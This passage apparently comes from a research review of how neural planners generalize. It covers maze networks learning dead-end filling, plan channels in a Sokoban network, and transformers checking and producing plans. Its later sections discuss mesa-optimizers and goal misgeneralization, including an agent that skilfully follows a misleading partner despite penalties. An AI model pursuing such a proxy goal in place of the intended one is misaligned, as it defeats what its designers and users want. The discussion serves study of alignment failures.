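The rule is correct for every connected maze without loops, whatever its size and however many openings the start has. Filling a dead end never disconnects the other cells or creates a loop, so they still form a connected maze without loops. Any such maze with more than one cell has at least two dead ends. When the filling stops, only the start and the finish can be dead ends, so both must be. A connected maze with no loops and exactly two dead ends is a single corridor, so the remaining cells are the path from start to finish.

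The rule fails on loops at every size, because each cell in a loop always keeps its two neighbours in that loop. Even if the loop doesn't touch the right path, both the loop and any side corridor leading to it stay. Running the rule for longer doesn't remove them.

Dead-end filling suits a network built from small filters because each decision depends only on a cell's immediate neighbours. *A Recurrent CNN Finds Maze Paths by Filling Dead Ends*, another Alignment Forum post, gives two reasons why training might lead to it. The training mazes have only one path from start to finish, so the network never has to compare path lengths. Training also rewards answers that are usable after any number of repetitions, which favours a fast method such as dead-end filling.

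### Larger mazes, loops and open starts

Knutson and colleagues tested DT-Net, the best maze network from Bansal and colleagues, and PI-Net. Both networks had trained on 9×9 mazes that had no loops and always started at a dead end. The separate tests of size, loops and starts make it possible to compare both networks with dead-end filling:

| Test mazes | DT-Net | PI-Net | Dead-end filling |
|---|---|---|---|
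| 9×9, no loops, dead-end start | 1.00 | 1.00 | always correct |
| Up to 99×99, no loops, dead-end start | 1.00 with 3,000 repetitions | lower above 59×59 | always correct |
| 9×9, no loops, start anywhere | 0.72 | 0.94 | always correct |
| With loops | falls rapidly as loops are added | falls rapidly as loops are added | always wrong |

To test the effect of size, Knutson and colleagues used 100 mazes at each of ten sizes. DT-Net solved all of them when it ran for long enough. PI-Net made mistakes on the largest mazes, and its accuracy was the same after 1,000 and 3,000 repetitions. At least some of PI-Net's difficulty with larger mazes comes from its solver rather than its learned weights. With the solver setting at 40, the value Anil and colleagues apparently used, PI-Net failed on every 49×49 maze. Knutson and colleagues had to raise the setting to 1,000 to get the results in the table.

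To add loops, they opened each remaining wall with some probability. A loop-free 9×9 maze in their system has 25 cells and 16 walls between neighbouring cells. If each wall opens with probability 0.1, 0.9¹⁶, or 19%, of the mazes still have no loops, and a network that follows dead-end filling would solve only those. DT-Net's accuracy did fall rapidly as the probability rose, and running it for more than 30 repetitions did not help.

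Knutson and colleagues also compared DT-Net's outputs with those of a dead-end filling program, because low accuracy alone would not identify the rule. The outputs were identical on 98.8% of 143,000 mazes with various sizes and numbers of loops. On mazes with loops, DT-Net made the program's mistake of leaving the loops in its answer. This is better evidence than agreement on loop-free mazes, where every correct solver gives the same answer. PI-Net's exact agreement with the program was low because its outputs often looked like those of dead-end filling with some segments missing.

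The results for open starts show that DT-Net cannot be running dead-end filling in its general form. That algorithm would solve all of these mazes, because it fills extra branches at the start like any others, but DT-Net failed on 28% of them even at the training size. Its accuracy on starts that were actually open was probably below 0.72, because some of the randomly chosen starts were still dead ends. Accuracy fell further as the number of openings increased.

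No training maze had a start with several openings, so the training data didn't determine what the network should do there. This would explain why mistakes were often in the start cell or right beside it, and why the failure rate stayed about the same in larger mazes, which still have only one start. But some outputs were missing large parts of the path, and Knutson and colleagues found no clear difference between the mazes that the networks solved and those they failed. DT-Net's behaviour around starts with several openings could be following some other rule or simply breaking down.

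Knutson and colleagues also checked whether the networks settle into a fixed state, which Bansal and colleagues had proposed to explain their success. PI-Net always did. DT-Net usually ended up alternating between two states, as it did in all 100 of the 39×39 mazes, and it still gave the right answer. Both states produce the same path, so the alternation doesn't affect the answer, but a program that waits for the network's state to stop changing might never stop.

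### Adding loops to the training data

Training on mazes with loops seems the obvious remedy. Knutson and colleagues trained networks from scratch on 9×9 mazes, some of which had loops. They used DT-Net's design and IT-Net, a simpler replacement for PI-Net. When each wall was opened with a probability of only 0.01, overall accuracy on the test mazes rose sharply, especially for DT-Net. At this setting, about 15% of the training mazes have a loop, usually only one.

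However, the new networks were worse at extrapolating to larger mazes. DT-Net had solved larger loop-free mazes perfectly when it trained without loops, but it did worse on larger mazes as its training data included more loops. Knutson and colleagues suspect that the loops led it to learn a different kind of algorithm, but they could not identify one, and the new networks' mistakes were less consistent.

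Part of the decline on larger mazes may come from the number of loops. With a wall-opening probability of 0.01, a 9×9 maze has 0.16 loops on average and a 59×59 maze has about eight, so a network trained on the small ones rarely sees two loops together. Choosing the shorter way around a loop may also be harder to extrapolate than dead-end filling, which only has to record whether each cell is filled. To choose the shorter way, a network has to compare distances, which grow with the maze. As the work on shortest paths showed, networks can do this reliably when their designers build in the right operations, but DT-Net lacks them.

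These results show a limit to the advice to train on more varied data. Training on mazes with loops ruled out dead-end filling, which was reliable on one class of mazes, but it did not lead the networks to a rule that works for all mazes. Their new behaviour was better on average but harder to predict.

### Is this goal misgeneralization?

Knutson and colleagues suggest that goal misgeneralization may explain the failures on mazes with loops, and they ask whether such networks learn the simplest algorithm that fits the training data. The training mazes leave the goal ambiguous because they have no loops, so "mark the shortest path", "mark any path" and "mark everything that is not in a dead end" all produce the same image. DT-Net's answers to mazes with loops fit only the last of these goals.

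But the case falls short of the definitions of goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues require that the original model could quickly learn the intended task, here handling loops. Knutson and colleagues retrained DT-Net from scratch, so their results do not show whether the original network could do this. Langosco and colleagues compare how well a system is described as an agent and as a device. DT-Net is better described as a device, because a short, fixed procedure predicts nearly all its outputs. It also takes no actions, unlike the reinforcement learning agent that runs to the corner of a maze where its reward was during training.

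The post on dead-end filling comes closer to describing a goal. It calls the network "technically a learned optimizer" because the network can connect any two points, though the post adds that the range of goals is very limited. However, the input image specifies those points, and filling dead ends doesn't involve predicting or comparing outcomes.

Rule misgeneralization describes the result better. Researchers know the rule, it matches the intended one on every training maze, and it predicts the network's mistakes on new mazes. Few other learned planners have evidence this specific. The evidence covers mazes with loops and dead-end starts but not open starts, where no one has found a rule that predicts DT-Net's behavior. Dead-end filling is simple, as the argument about simplicity would predict, but these experiments did not test whether DT-Net learned it because it is simple.

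### How a Sokoban network stores its plan

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) studies a network trained by reinforcement learning, whereas the maze networks learned from correct solutions. The network's design comes from earlier work by Arthur Guez and colleagues. The training levels were 10×10 grids, including the outer walls, with four boxes and four targets. The network earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 point for each box it pushed onto a target. It lost 1 point for each box it pushed off a target and 0.1 points for each step. It runs its three recurrent layers three times before each action and carries its internal state over to the next action.

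Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a plan in that state by training probes, which are simple formulas that predict something from a network's internal numbers. One probe predicted the direction in which a box would next leave each square, and it was right for at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. They then changed the state so that the probe predicted a different direction. In 82.5% of the cases they tested, doing this with at least one alternative direction changed what the agent did. The state therefore contains a plan that affects the agent's behaviour.

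The plan improves when the agent computes for longer. Six extra rounds of computation before the first move raised the success rate by 4.7 percentage points, mostly because the agent was less likely to push a box too early and make the level unsolvable. The agent sometimes walks in a circle early in a level without touching a box. The extra rounds removed about 75% of these circles, which suggests that the agent had been circling to gain time for planning.

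In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then found that one can read the plan directly from the network's state, without a probe. The state consists of 96 channels, each a grid of numbers corresponding to the level's squares. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high number at a square means that a box on that square will move right. Taufeeque and colleagues identified 59 channels that hold parts of the plan. Erasing what these channels had stored from the previous step cut the success rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37.

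By examining the weights between these channels, they worked out how the network builds a plan:

1. Filters detect the boxes and targets and place the first pieces of a path beside them.
2. Other filters extend each piece by one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They continue straight more strongly than they turn.
3. Walls produce negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it, so that another path can emerge.
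4. Where two directions compete on a square, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one remains.

Four other networks, trained separately, had similar channels and filters.

This procedure seems to favor the path that is completed first, which is normally the shorter one because paths grow at a steady rate. Taufeeque and colleagues set the network's initial state so that it already contained two partial paths from a box to a target. One path was 13 squares long in total and the other was seven, and each had two squares missing. The network completed both and chose the longer one. When the researchers left three squares missing from the long path and two from the short one, it chose the short one. The training reward penalizes every step, so the intended rule is to take the shortest path, and the learned rule agrees with it except in a state that the researchers created artificially.

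Taufeeque and colleagues describe the network as a mesa-optimizer, a learned system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. The network works out where pushes lead and drops paths that hit walls, which is more than a fixed list of reactions would do. This comes closer to Ngo and colleagues' definition of an internally represented goal than any of the evidence on DT-Net does. But the 2024 study looked for a value attached to each complete plan and did not find one. The evidence supports attributing a goal to the network in the limited sense of connecting boxes to the targets in the image.

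### A plan that fades on larger levels

The network's final layer accepts only 10×10 levels. To use the network on larger ones, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced this layer with probes that read the next action from the recurrent layers. They tested it on collections of levels made for people. It solved 221 of 486 levels (45%) that were no larger than 10×10, but only 64 of 484 (13%) that were larger in both dimensions. The largest had about three to four times the area of a training level. These figures do not isolate the effect of size, because the larger levels may also be harder puzzles. The probes also add errors, since they chose the same action as the original layer in only about 78% of cases on medium-difficulty levels.

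A cleaner test used levels where the agent has to push boxes along a zigzag corridor, which is easy to understand but requires a long path. The network solved every such level up to 15×15 and failed on all the larger ones, however much extra time it had. In those, it pushed boxes through some of the lanes but never found the whole path.

The 2025 study shows why the network fails on larger levels. On a 40×40 level, the activations that represent the plan weaken with each square, and the plan fades out after 10 to 15 squares. The network had trained only on small levels, where its filters never had to carry a plan much further. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that update and maintain the plan by 1.2, without retraining. The network then solved the 40×40 level and zigzag levels up to 25×25, but the plan still faded on much larger levels.

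A larger factor does not always extend the range. According to the main text of the 2025 paper, a factor of 1.4 solved the 40×40 level, but the detailed account in the appendix credits 1.2 and reports that with 1.4 the plan got stuck in a loop and the other activity became chaotic. An invented example shows why only a narrow range of factors might work. Suppose the signal keeps 80% of its strength with each square, so 3.5% remains after 15 squares. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 raises the 80% to 96%, which leaves 54% after 15 squares and 20% after 40. Multiplying them by 1.4 raises it to 112%, so the signal grows more than fivefold over 15 squares. The real network behaves in a more complicated way because it limits how large its numbers can get, but small errors still compound with distance.

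This is a capability failure, because the Sokoban network starts on the intended task but fails to finish it. Where the plan is still visible, it leads boxes towards targets, and strengthening the signal lets the network finish the level without any new information about the goal. A similar adjustment would not help DT-Net with loops, because dead-end filling leaves them in place however strongly or for however long the network applies it. The Sokoban network could also be described as following the rule "plan at most 15 squares ahead", much as the parking policy delivers at most three packages, but the parking policy completes an orderly task of its own.

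## Can transformers learn planning rules that hold for longer plans and more objects?

A larger planning instance gives a transformer a longer sequence to read and usually more object names. Researchers have trained transformers both to check plans and to make them. To check a plan, a transformer must track which facts are true as the plan proceeds, so it can decide whether each action is possible and whether the final state satisfies the goal. To make a plan, it must also choose the actions. A theory now predicts when transformers can learn to check plans of any length, but the evidence on making plans is almost entirely experimental.

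### Checking a plan by counting

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it cannot work through a long plan one action at a time unless it writes down intermediate results. However, its attention can average over all earlier positions at once, which lets it work out how often something has happened. C-RASP, a small programming language that Yang and Chiang introduced in 2024, describes what a transformer can compute in this way. A C-RASP program can count the earlier positions that meet a condition. It can also add, subtract and compare these counts, and combine the results with "and" and "not". An extended version can also look back a fixed number of symbols.

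Huang, Yang and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under an idealized model of training, transformers generalize to longer inputs on every task that has a program in this extended version. In experiments, transformers failed on longer inputs in several tasks that provably have no such program.

*On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* applies this theory to planning. The paper distinguishes four classes of domain by how their actions change facts, which determines whether counting is enough to check a plan.

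| Class | What its actions may do | How to tell whether a fact is true now |
|---|---|---|
| Delete-free | Make facts true, but never false | It was true at the start, or some action has made it true |
| Well-formed | Have only effects that really change a fact | Starting value (0 or 1) plus additions minus removals equals 1 |
| STRIPS | Have a fixed list of effects, some of which may change nothing | Find the latest action that affects the fact |
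| Conditional effects | Have effects that depend on the current state | May require knowing whether a number of changes is odd or even |

A domain about coloured balls in bags shows the difference between the second and third rows. Suppose a bag starts empty and the plan is "add red, add red, remove red". In the STRIPS version, adding red to a bag that already contains red is legal but changes nothing, and removing red leaves no red in the bag.

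| Action | Is red in the bag? | Additions minus removals |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | no | 0 |
| Add red | yes | 1 |
| Add red | yes | 2 |
| Remove red | no | 1 |

At the end the bag holds no red, but the count is 1, so the counting rule gives the wrong answer. In the well-formed version, the agent may add a colour only if it is absent and remove it only if it is present. The second "add red" is then illegal, and the counting rule detects this because the count is already 1. In any legal plan, additions and removals of red alternate, so the count is always 0 or 1 and correctly shows whether the bag holds red, however long the plan is.

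In the STRIPS version, only the latest action on red matters. The totals can't be used to tell which action that was, because "add, remove" and "remove, add" have the same totals but opposite results. C-RASP programs can detect some kinds of order by building counts on top of other counts. But Huang, Yang and colleagues proved that no C-RASP program can find the latest change in sequences of every length. They also proved that none of them can determine parity (whether a count is odd or even). Parity matters in the puzzle Lights Out, where pressing a light toggles it and its neighbours.

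Many standard domains are well-formed. Lifting a block in Blocksworld, for example, requires an empty gripper and leaves it full, so the effect always changes something. The researchers checked the ten domains of the 2023 planning competition's learning track by hand and judged seven of them well-formed, including Ferry but not Satellite.

### More objects and an idealized learner

If the objects are fixed, a C-RASP program can have a separate line for every possible action, such as "add red to bag 3". A larger instance has objects that don't appear in any of these lines. The extension C\*-RASP solves this by adding one operation that checks whether the names in two places match without identifying either name. To check the action "pick up ball 7 in room 2", a program can look in the starting state for a fact that places a ball in a room, then test whether both names match those in the action,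 so the same program also works for ball 700.

With this operation, the researchers proved that every delete-free or well-formed domain has a C\*-RASP program that checks all its plans, regardless of length or number of objects. Some STRIPS domains and some domains with conditional effects have no such program, so the theory predicts that a transformer will not generalize on them.

The proof assumes an idealized learner to get from the existence of a program to a trained network. For inputs of length *n*, the learner considers only transformers that store each weight with limited precision and that depend on how positions and object names relate to each other, not on their individual identities. It keeps those that are correct on every input up to length *n*/2 with at most *n*/2 object names, then chooses the simplest by a measure that penalizes depth, large weights and interactions between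 distant positions. If the task has a C\*-RASP program, then for every *n* above some length *N*₀, the chosen transformer is correct on all inputs up to length *n*.

The proof works because these restrictions leave only a finite number of algorithms. Each algorithm that fails to generalize makes a mistake at some finite length, so the learner eventually rejects all the algorithms that fail.

This learner avoids the underdetermination problem because its definition assumes much of the solution. Real training uses only a sample of the possible inputs, and gradient descent may not find the simplest network that fits them. The theorem also gives no value for *N*₀, so we cannot use it to determine whether training on plans of 100 actions is enough. It covers transformers that answer immediately, without intermediate steps, and that either have a separate learned code for each position or have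 no position codes. It does not cover the rotary encodings that the Llama models use, which represent the distance between positions.

### Tests on plans of up to 200 actions

To test these predictions, the researchers trained eight-layer transformers from scratch on plans of 11 to 100 actions and evaluated them on plans of 101 to 200 actions. Half the plans were valid, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

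Lights Out showed the sharpest contrast between actions with conditional effects and well-formed actions. The grid always had 25 lights, so only the plans grew. With conditional effects, accuracy was no better than guessing even at the plan lengths used in training, so the transformers had failed to learn the task at all. The well-formed version has a separate action for every light and every on–off combination of that light and its neighbours, 512 actions in all, and with it the transformers generalized perfectly to longer plans. Its action names record which of these lights were on before each press, so the plan already contains much of the state information that the transformers would otherwise have to track.

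The transformers also did well in a version of Gripper with heavy balls. For plans of 180 to 199 actions with 140 objects, they reached 98.1% accuracy in the well-formed version and 90.1% in the delete-free version.

The coloured-ball domain compares well-formed and STRIPS actions directly:

| Version | 100 actions, 13 objects | 100 actions, 15 objects | 181–200 actions, 15 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
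| Well-formed | 99.98% | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| STRIPS | 80.2% | 66.6% | 63.5% |

Accuracy was nearly perfect for both versions on plans like those in training. The researchers set the number of bag–colour pairs at about a quarter of the plan length, so a training plan with 100 actions had about 25 pairs and ten objects. Most of the STRIPS version's decline appeared when the number of objects rose to 15, and doubling the plan length then made only a small difference. For the test, the researchers drew object names at random from a list large enough for the biggest instances, so the results show the effect of more objects appearing together but not of names that never occurred in training.

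The STRIPS transformer must have learned something better than counting additions and removals, because counting would already have failed in training, where plans could contain redundant actions. Whatever it learned still failed on larger instances, and the experiments do not show what it was.

Training on optimal plans would be more likely to produce the counting rule. An optimal plan never adds red twice, so counting and looking for the latest change always give the same answer. A transformer trained only on optimal plans could learn to count and then make consistent mistakes on longer, more wasteful plans. That would be rule misgeneralization, but the experiments did not include this case.

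### Finding the latest change

If ordinary attention has trouble finding the latest relevant action, designers can change the attention mechanism. Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025), in *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, used "stick-breaking" attention. When the network processes position *i*, it gives each earlier position *j* a relevance score *S*(*i*, *j*) between 0 and 1, then turns the scores into weights:

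$$S'(i,j)=S(i,j)\prod_{k=j+1}^{i-1}\bigl(1-S(i,k)\bigr)$$

Each relevant action therefore reduces the weight of all earlier actions. Suppose the network must determine whether the bag contains red, and each of the three actions on red has a score of 0.9. "Remove red" gets a weight of 0.9, the second "add red" gets 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the first gets 0.009. The latest action correctly gets most of the weight. Unrelated actions in between would not change these weights, however many there were, if their scores were exactly zero.

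Núñez-Molina and colleagues trained transformers to predict whether each action in a sequence was possible, given the actions before it. Training sequences had up to 50 actions and test sequences up to 200, except in the maze domain, where the limits were 200 and 400. A sequence counted as correct only if the network was right about every action in it. The table shows the percentage of correct test sequences, and its last column shows the approximate share of test sequences within the training length limit, based on how the researchers sampled lengths.

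| Domain | Stick-breaking attention | Ordinary attention, fixed position codes | Ordinary attention, rotary codes | Sequences of familiar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 99.8 | 23.7 | 36.3 | 25 |
| Ferry | 99.9 | 25.8 | 53.0 | 25 |
| Sliding tiles | 99.7 | 25.3 | 40.2 | 25 |
| Logistics | 98.7 | 28.1 | 41.2 | 25 |
| Maze | 95.8 | 51.0 | 57.8 | 50 |

The scores with fixed position codes are close to the last column in every domain, as we would expect from a network that handles nearly all sequences of familiar length and almost none that are longer. Rotary codes extended the range somewhat. The stick-breaking network had both a new attention mechanism and no position codes, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed to its advantage.

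The researchers also built a "STRIPS Transformer", whose weights directly represent which facts each action requires, adds and removes. It has one attention head for each fact. Although it can express the right rules exactly, it was less reliable than the stick-breaking network, and some training runs never reached high accuracy. Núñez-Molina and colleagues suspect that its constrained design makes it harder to train with gradient descent.

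Their most informative result concerns the networks that failed on long sequences. The researchers recovered explicit action rules from each network by querying it after every step of a sequence about which facts were true. They counted a fact as a precondition if it held in at least 95% of the cases where the action occurred, and they identified effects by majority. They then gave the recovered rules to a conventional planner.

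Rules recovered from short sequences solved every test problem in four domains and 98% in the maze domain, even when they came from networks with ordinary attention. When rules were recovered from long sequences, those from the network with fixed position codes solved at most 1% of problems in any domain. So these networks had learned the right effects of individual actions but failed to track the state over many steps, which is a capability failure. The remedy was to extract the rules and apply them with a program that tracks the state correctly.

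The objects were the same in training and testing, with at most eight blocks in Blocksworld, so these results cover longer sequences and new combinations of starting states and goals, but not more objects.

### Long paths from short ones

A transformer that can check plans may not be able to make them. For STRIPS domains with a fixed set of facts, a conventional program can check a plan in polynomial time, while finding one is PSPACE-complete. These complexity classes do not necessarily predict which task is harder for a transformer. The negative results in *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* also depend on plans that loop, which a good planner would avoid.

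Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, studied a simple kind of plan, the shortest path between two points on a grid with some connections blocked. They trained eight-layer transformers in two stages. The transformers first learned the layouts of all the maps from random walks, then learned to produce shortest paths on one map with 2,000 points. They were given only the names of the start and the destination, and they answered with a list of compass directions, without intermediate reasoning.

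The networks found over 90% of the shortest paths of lengths seen in training on maps that had not appeared in the second stage, though they had already learned the layouts of those maps. They could evidently apply what they had learned about shortest paths to different maps. But success fell sharply on longer paths, whether or not the map had appeared in the second stage.

A longer path might fail simply because it contains more places to go wrong. To test this, Tong and colleagues split each long path into two halves of familiar length and asked the network to solve each half separately. The success rate on long paths then has two parts:

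$$P(\text{long})=P(\text{long}\mid\text{both halves})\,P(\text{both halves})+P(\text{long, but not both halves})$$

| | 21–30 steps | 31–40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Long path solved | 0.774 | 0.530 |
| Both halves solved | 0.846 | 0.796 |
| Long path solved, given that both halves were | 0.811 | 0.589 |
| Long path solved, but not both halves | 0.082 | 0.061 |

The success rate in the longer group was 0.530 (0.589 × 0.796 + 0.061). The halves were only slightly harder to solve than in the shorter group, but the chance of solving the whole path when both halves were solvable fell from 0.811 to 0.589. If that chance had stayed at 0.811, the success rate in the longer group would have been 0.707.

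This is also worse than the usual argument about accumulating errors predicts. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn, 2024) illustrates that argument with a model that is right 99% of the time at each step and so completes 100 steps without error only 36.6% of the time. If the error rate per step were constant, the network would complete a long path about as often as it completes both halves, or 79.6% of the time in the longer group. It succeeded only 53.0% of the time, so it made more errors per step on longer paths.

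Tong and colleagues call this "recursive instability", meaning that the network cannot reliably keep applying a rule it has learned. But splitting a path in their test also gives the network a correct halfway point that it would otherwise have to find, so some failures may instead come from choosing a route over a longer distance. Unfamiliar sequence lengths are a less likely cause, because the random walks in the first stage were much longer than the shortest paths in the second.

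Reinforcement learning did not solve the problem. The researchers rewarded the network only when it produced a valid shortest path, and continued training for up to about 20 passes through the data. This prevented the decline that extended supervised training caused, but the network never outperformed the best supervised one. Networks trained with the two methods made nearly the same kinds of mistakes in the same proportions.

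The researchers used extra computation at test time by sampling ten paths and taking either the most common or the shortest. Taking the shortest raised success at every length, but success still fell as paths grew longer. With this method, the network trained by reinforcement learning did only about as well as the supervised network did with a single attempt.

Adding longer paths of 32 or 34 steps, about 1% of the training data, raised success on 30-step paths to nearly 90%. Paths of 22 or 24 steps helped little even when they made up 12% of the data, and paths of 80 steps made performance worse. Slightly longer examples therefore extend the range of path lengths the network can solve, but this doesn't show that it has learned a rule that works for every length.

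Like coverage, the success rate does not show how the network failed. A route that reaches the destination by a detour counts as a failure, just like a route that ends somewhere else.

### Producing plans for larger instances

PlanGPT (Rossetti and colleagues, 2024) is a transformer that reads a problem's starting facts and goal and writes out a plan. It did well on new instances from the same generator settings as its training data. Huang and colleagues criticized this test because a model could pass it by adapting fragments of plans it had seen. They trained language models on plans of 3 to 16 actions, tested them on plans of 17 to 32, and found that training on example plans alone did not produce robust planning. Reinforcement learning that gave partial credit for matching part of a correct plan raised the share of valid plans on longer problems by 7%.

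*Symmetry-Aware Transformer Training for Automated Planning* (Fritzsche, Gestrin and Seipp, 2026) attributes much of PlanGPT's difficulty to how it reads an instance. Object names are arbitrary, so eight objects can be labelled with eight available names in 8! = 40,320 equivalent ways. The order of the facts is also arbitrary, and PlanGPT has to learn from examples that neither names nor order matter. It also learns a separate code for each position in the sequence, and larger instances use positions for which it has learned no code.

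The symmetry-aware transformers read the facts as an unordered set and use no positional encodings. During training, the network processes two copies of each instance that differ only in their object names, and it is penalised if its attention or internal activations differ between the copies. One version generates plans, while another estimates the distance to the goal and moves to the neighbouring state with the lowest estimate.

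Gupta, Pallagani and colleagues (2026), in *On Sample-Efficient Generalized Planning via Learned Transition Models*, tried another approach on the same instances. Their models predict a numerical description of the next state on the way to the goal. A conventional program then uses the true action rules to generate every possible next state, and chooses the action whose result is closest to the prediction. The models are a small recurrent network and a collection of decision trees, not transformers, and the best versions describe states with the same recolouring test that limits graph networks.

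The table shows the percentage of larger instances that each method solved. In the "legal actions" columns, a program prevents the transformer from choosing impossible actions. In the "updated state" column, the program also calculates the state after each action and gives it to the transformer as a new starting state.

| Domain | PlanGPT, legal actions | Symmetry-aware, legal actions | Symmetry-aware, updated state | Symmetry-aware, distance estimates | Best learned transition model |
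|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 0 | 13 | 0 | 5 | 50 |
| Gripper | 0 | 15 | 79 | 2 | 42 or 25 |
| Visitall | 2 | 15 | 64 | 42 | 100 |
| Logistics | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Gupta and colleagues give two different figures for Gripper. Their column is also somewhat optimistic, because it shows the best of several models for each domain, selected after testing. The decision trees did best in Blocksworld and Visitall, where an agent must visit every cell of a grid, but solved none of the larger Gripper instances.

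PlanGPT's results partly reflect a lack of data. Its original training used about 70,000 instances per domain, whereas the training set here was small, with only nine Blocksworld instances before augmentation. The comparison therefore shows that PlanGPT does not extrapolate from a few small examples, but it is weaker evidence of how well the same design could perform with more data.

Giving the symmetry-aware transformer the correct state before every action raised its success from 15% to 79% in Gripper and from 15% to 64% in Visitall. Its choice of actions was often good enough on larger instances when it did not have to track their effects. This fits the results of Núñez-Molina and colleagues, whose networks had learned the effects of single actions but failed to track the state over long sequences. In Blocksworld, however, success fell from 13% to zero when the state was updated. Errors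 in tracking the state cannot explain that failure, since the transformer was given the correct state each time.

The results of Gupta and colleagues don't quite establish their claim that learning how a domain changes helps a model generalize better than learning to write actions. Their model receives the current state and the goal but no action, so it predicts the state a good plan would reach next. This is closer to a policy than to a model of what actions do. The program supplies the actual effects of actions at every step, so the advantage could come from these effects and from the size-independent description of states. When that description was replaced with one that had a fixed slot for each object, the models solved at most 16% of the larger instances in any domain.

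Every method did poorly on Logistics, but problem size is probably not the main reason. Even on problems similar in size to those in training, the symmetry-aware transformers solved at most 26% and PlanGPT 44%. Fritzsche and colleagues point to the limit on what graph networks can express. This limit applies directly to the state descriptions that Gupta and colleagues used, but it less clearly explains the transformers' failures.

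Transformers also still do worse than graph networks where the two are roughly comparable. The Blocksworld instances here covered the same sizes as in the 2022 experiments by Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner, though the two tasks may differ in detail. The graph network in those experiments solved every test instance when prevented from revisiting states, while the best symmetry-aware transformer solved 13%.

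### Keeping the work outside the network

If tracking the state is the weak point, a program can store the state outside the transformer and give it only what it needs for the next step. In *Planning with Transformers*, Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026) call their version "Chain of Computation". The transformer works in a loop with an external memory divided into blocks. In each round, it reads one block, writes any new instructions into further blocks, outputs actions, and gives the number of the block to read next. Its input therefore stays about the same length however long the plan becomes.

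The researchers supplied the planning procedure through the training examples. In Blocksworld, for instance, the transformer learned to move all the blocks to the table and then build the goal towers. It trained on 500 instances for each number of blocks from five to 40 and then solved all the new instances at every size. With eight blocks, it solved all 40,320 possible starting arrangements of a single tower.

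In the Towers of Hanoi, the transformer used its memory as a stack and trained on 85% of the individual instructions needed for up to 20 disks. It then solved every size from one to 20. The largest puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves, so a transformer can follow a recursive rule for a very long time when it doesn't have to remember everything it has done. Another version carried out depth-first search, which follows a path until it ends and then backs up, in mazes of up to 31×31 cells. It failed in one of 450 searches, but these mazes, like DT-Net's training mazes, had no loops.

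In the Pancake Puzzle, the agent sorts a stack by flipping the top part of it, and the training procedure repeatedly finds the largest pancake that is out of place. No training stack was already sorted. When the researchers tested the transformer on a sorted stack of eight, it treated the smallest pancake as out of place and flipped it twice. This did no harm, since flipping a single pancake changes nothing. But the mistake resembles rule misgeneralization on a very small scale, because the transformer kept applying the procedure when it should have done nothing.

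These experiments do not test size generalization, because the training and test instances covered the same range of sizes. Futuhi and Sturtevant leave that test to future work, but an earlier version of their Towers of Hanoi experiment suggests why larger puzzles might cause failures. In that version, the transformer had to calculate the number of the next memory block. It solved 92% of puzzles with up to 15 disks when 5% of the instructions were held out of training, but only 41% when half were held out. Most failures involved disk or instruction numbers that were absent from training, and larger puzzles would introduce more of both.

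## When does a planner pursue a different goal instead of just failing?

Most of the networks described so far either broke down on larger problems or failed in ways that no one examined closely. The clearest cases of an agent competently pursuing a different goal come from reinforcement learning, where researchers trained agents in simple games, changed one feature, and recorded what the agents did. That feature was usually the position of objects or their proportions, and hardly ever the size of the problem.

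### What an experiment has to show

An agent in *Goal Misgeneralization*, by Shah and colleagues, failed in two ways. It had to move around obstacles and visit five coloured spheres in an order it did not know at the start. Each correct visit earned a reward and each wrong one a penalty. In training, the agent often had a partner that visited the spheres in the right order, and it learned to follow this partner. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure. When they gave it a partner that always chose a wrong sphere, the agent followed skilfully and scored far worse than random movement would have. It kept following even though its input included the penalties it had just received.

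To show that an agent has a wrong goal, an experiment must show that the agent misses the intended goal, reaches another goal at a high rate, and had little or no reason in training to prefer the intended one. If the other goal clearly earned less reward in training, the agent may never have learned its task, as was probably true of the networks that delivered only one package. Shah and colleagues also require the other goal to be non-trivial, because otherwise an agent stuck in a corner would count as pursuing the goal of staying there.

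The strictest condition on training is goal-environment ambiguity, as Friedl and colleagues define it. If *U* is the intended utility, *Ũ* is the other one and *S* is the set of training distributions, it requires that

$$\arg\max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\sigma}[U]\;=\;\arg\max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\sigma}[\tilde U]\qquad\text{for every }\sigma\in S$$

Suppose that under a new distribution, every policy that is optimal for *Ũ* is very bad for *U*. Friedl and colleagues prove that if a training method can produce any agent that is optimal in training, it can also produce one that optimizes *Ũ* under the new distribution. They don't show how likely this is, which depends on the learner's inductive bias.

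The proxy and intended goals do not have to match perfectly in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) calls a level (such as a particular maze) non-distinguishing if every policy optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. In a distinguishing level, some policy optimal for the proxy goal loses more than an amount *C* of the intended reward.

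Suppose total reward ranges from 0 to 1 and training may stop at any policy within 0.02 of the best average. If 1% of the training levels are distinguishing, a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most 0.01 on average, so training may stop there. If 90% of the levels in later use are distinguishing and *C* is 0.5, the same policy can lose more than 0.45 on average. In Delivery, instances with up to three packages are non-distinguishing for the capped goal "deliver up to three", so a training set with only a few larger instances may not rule out that goal.

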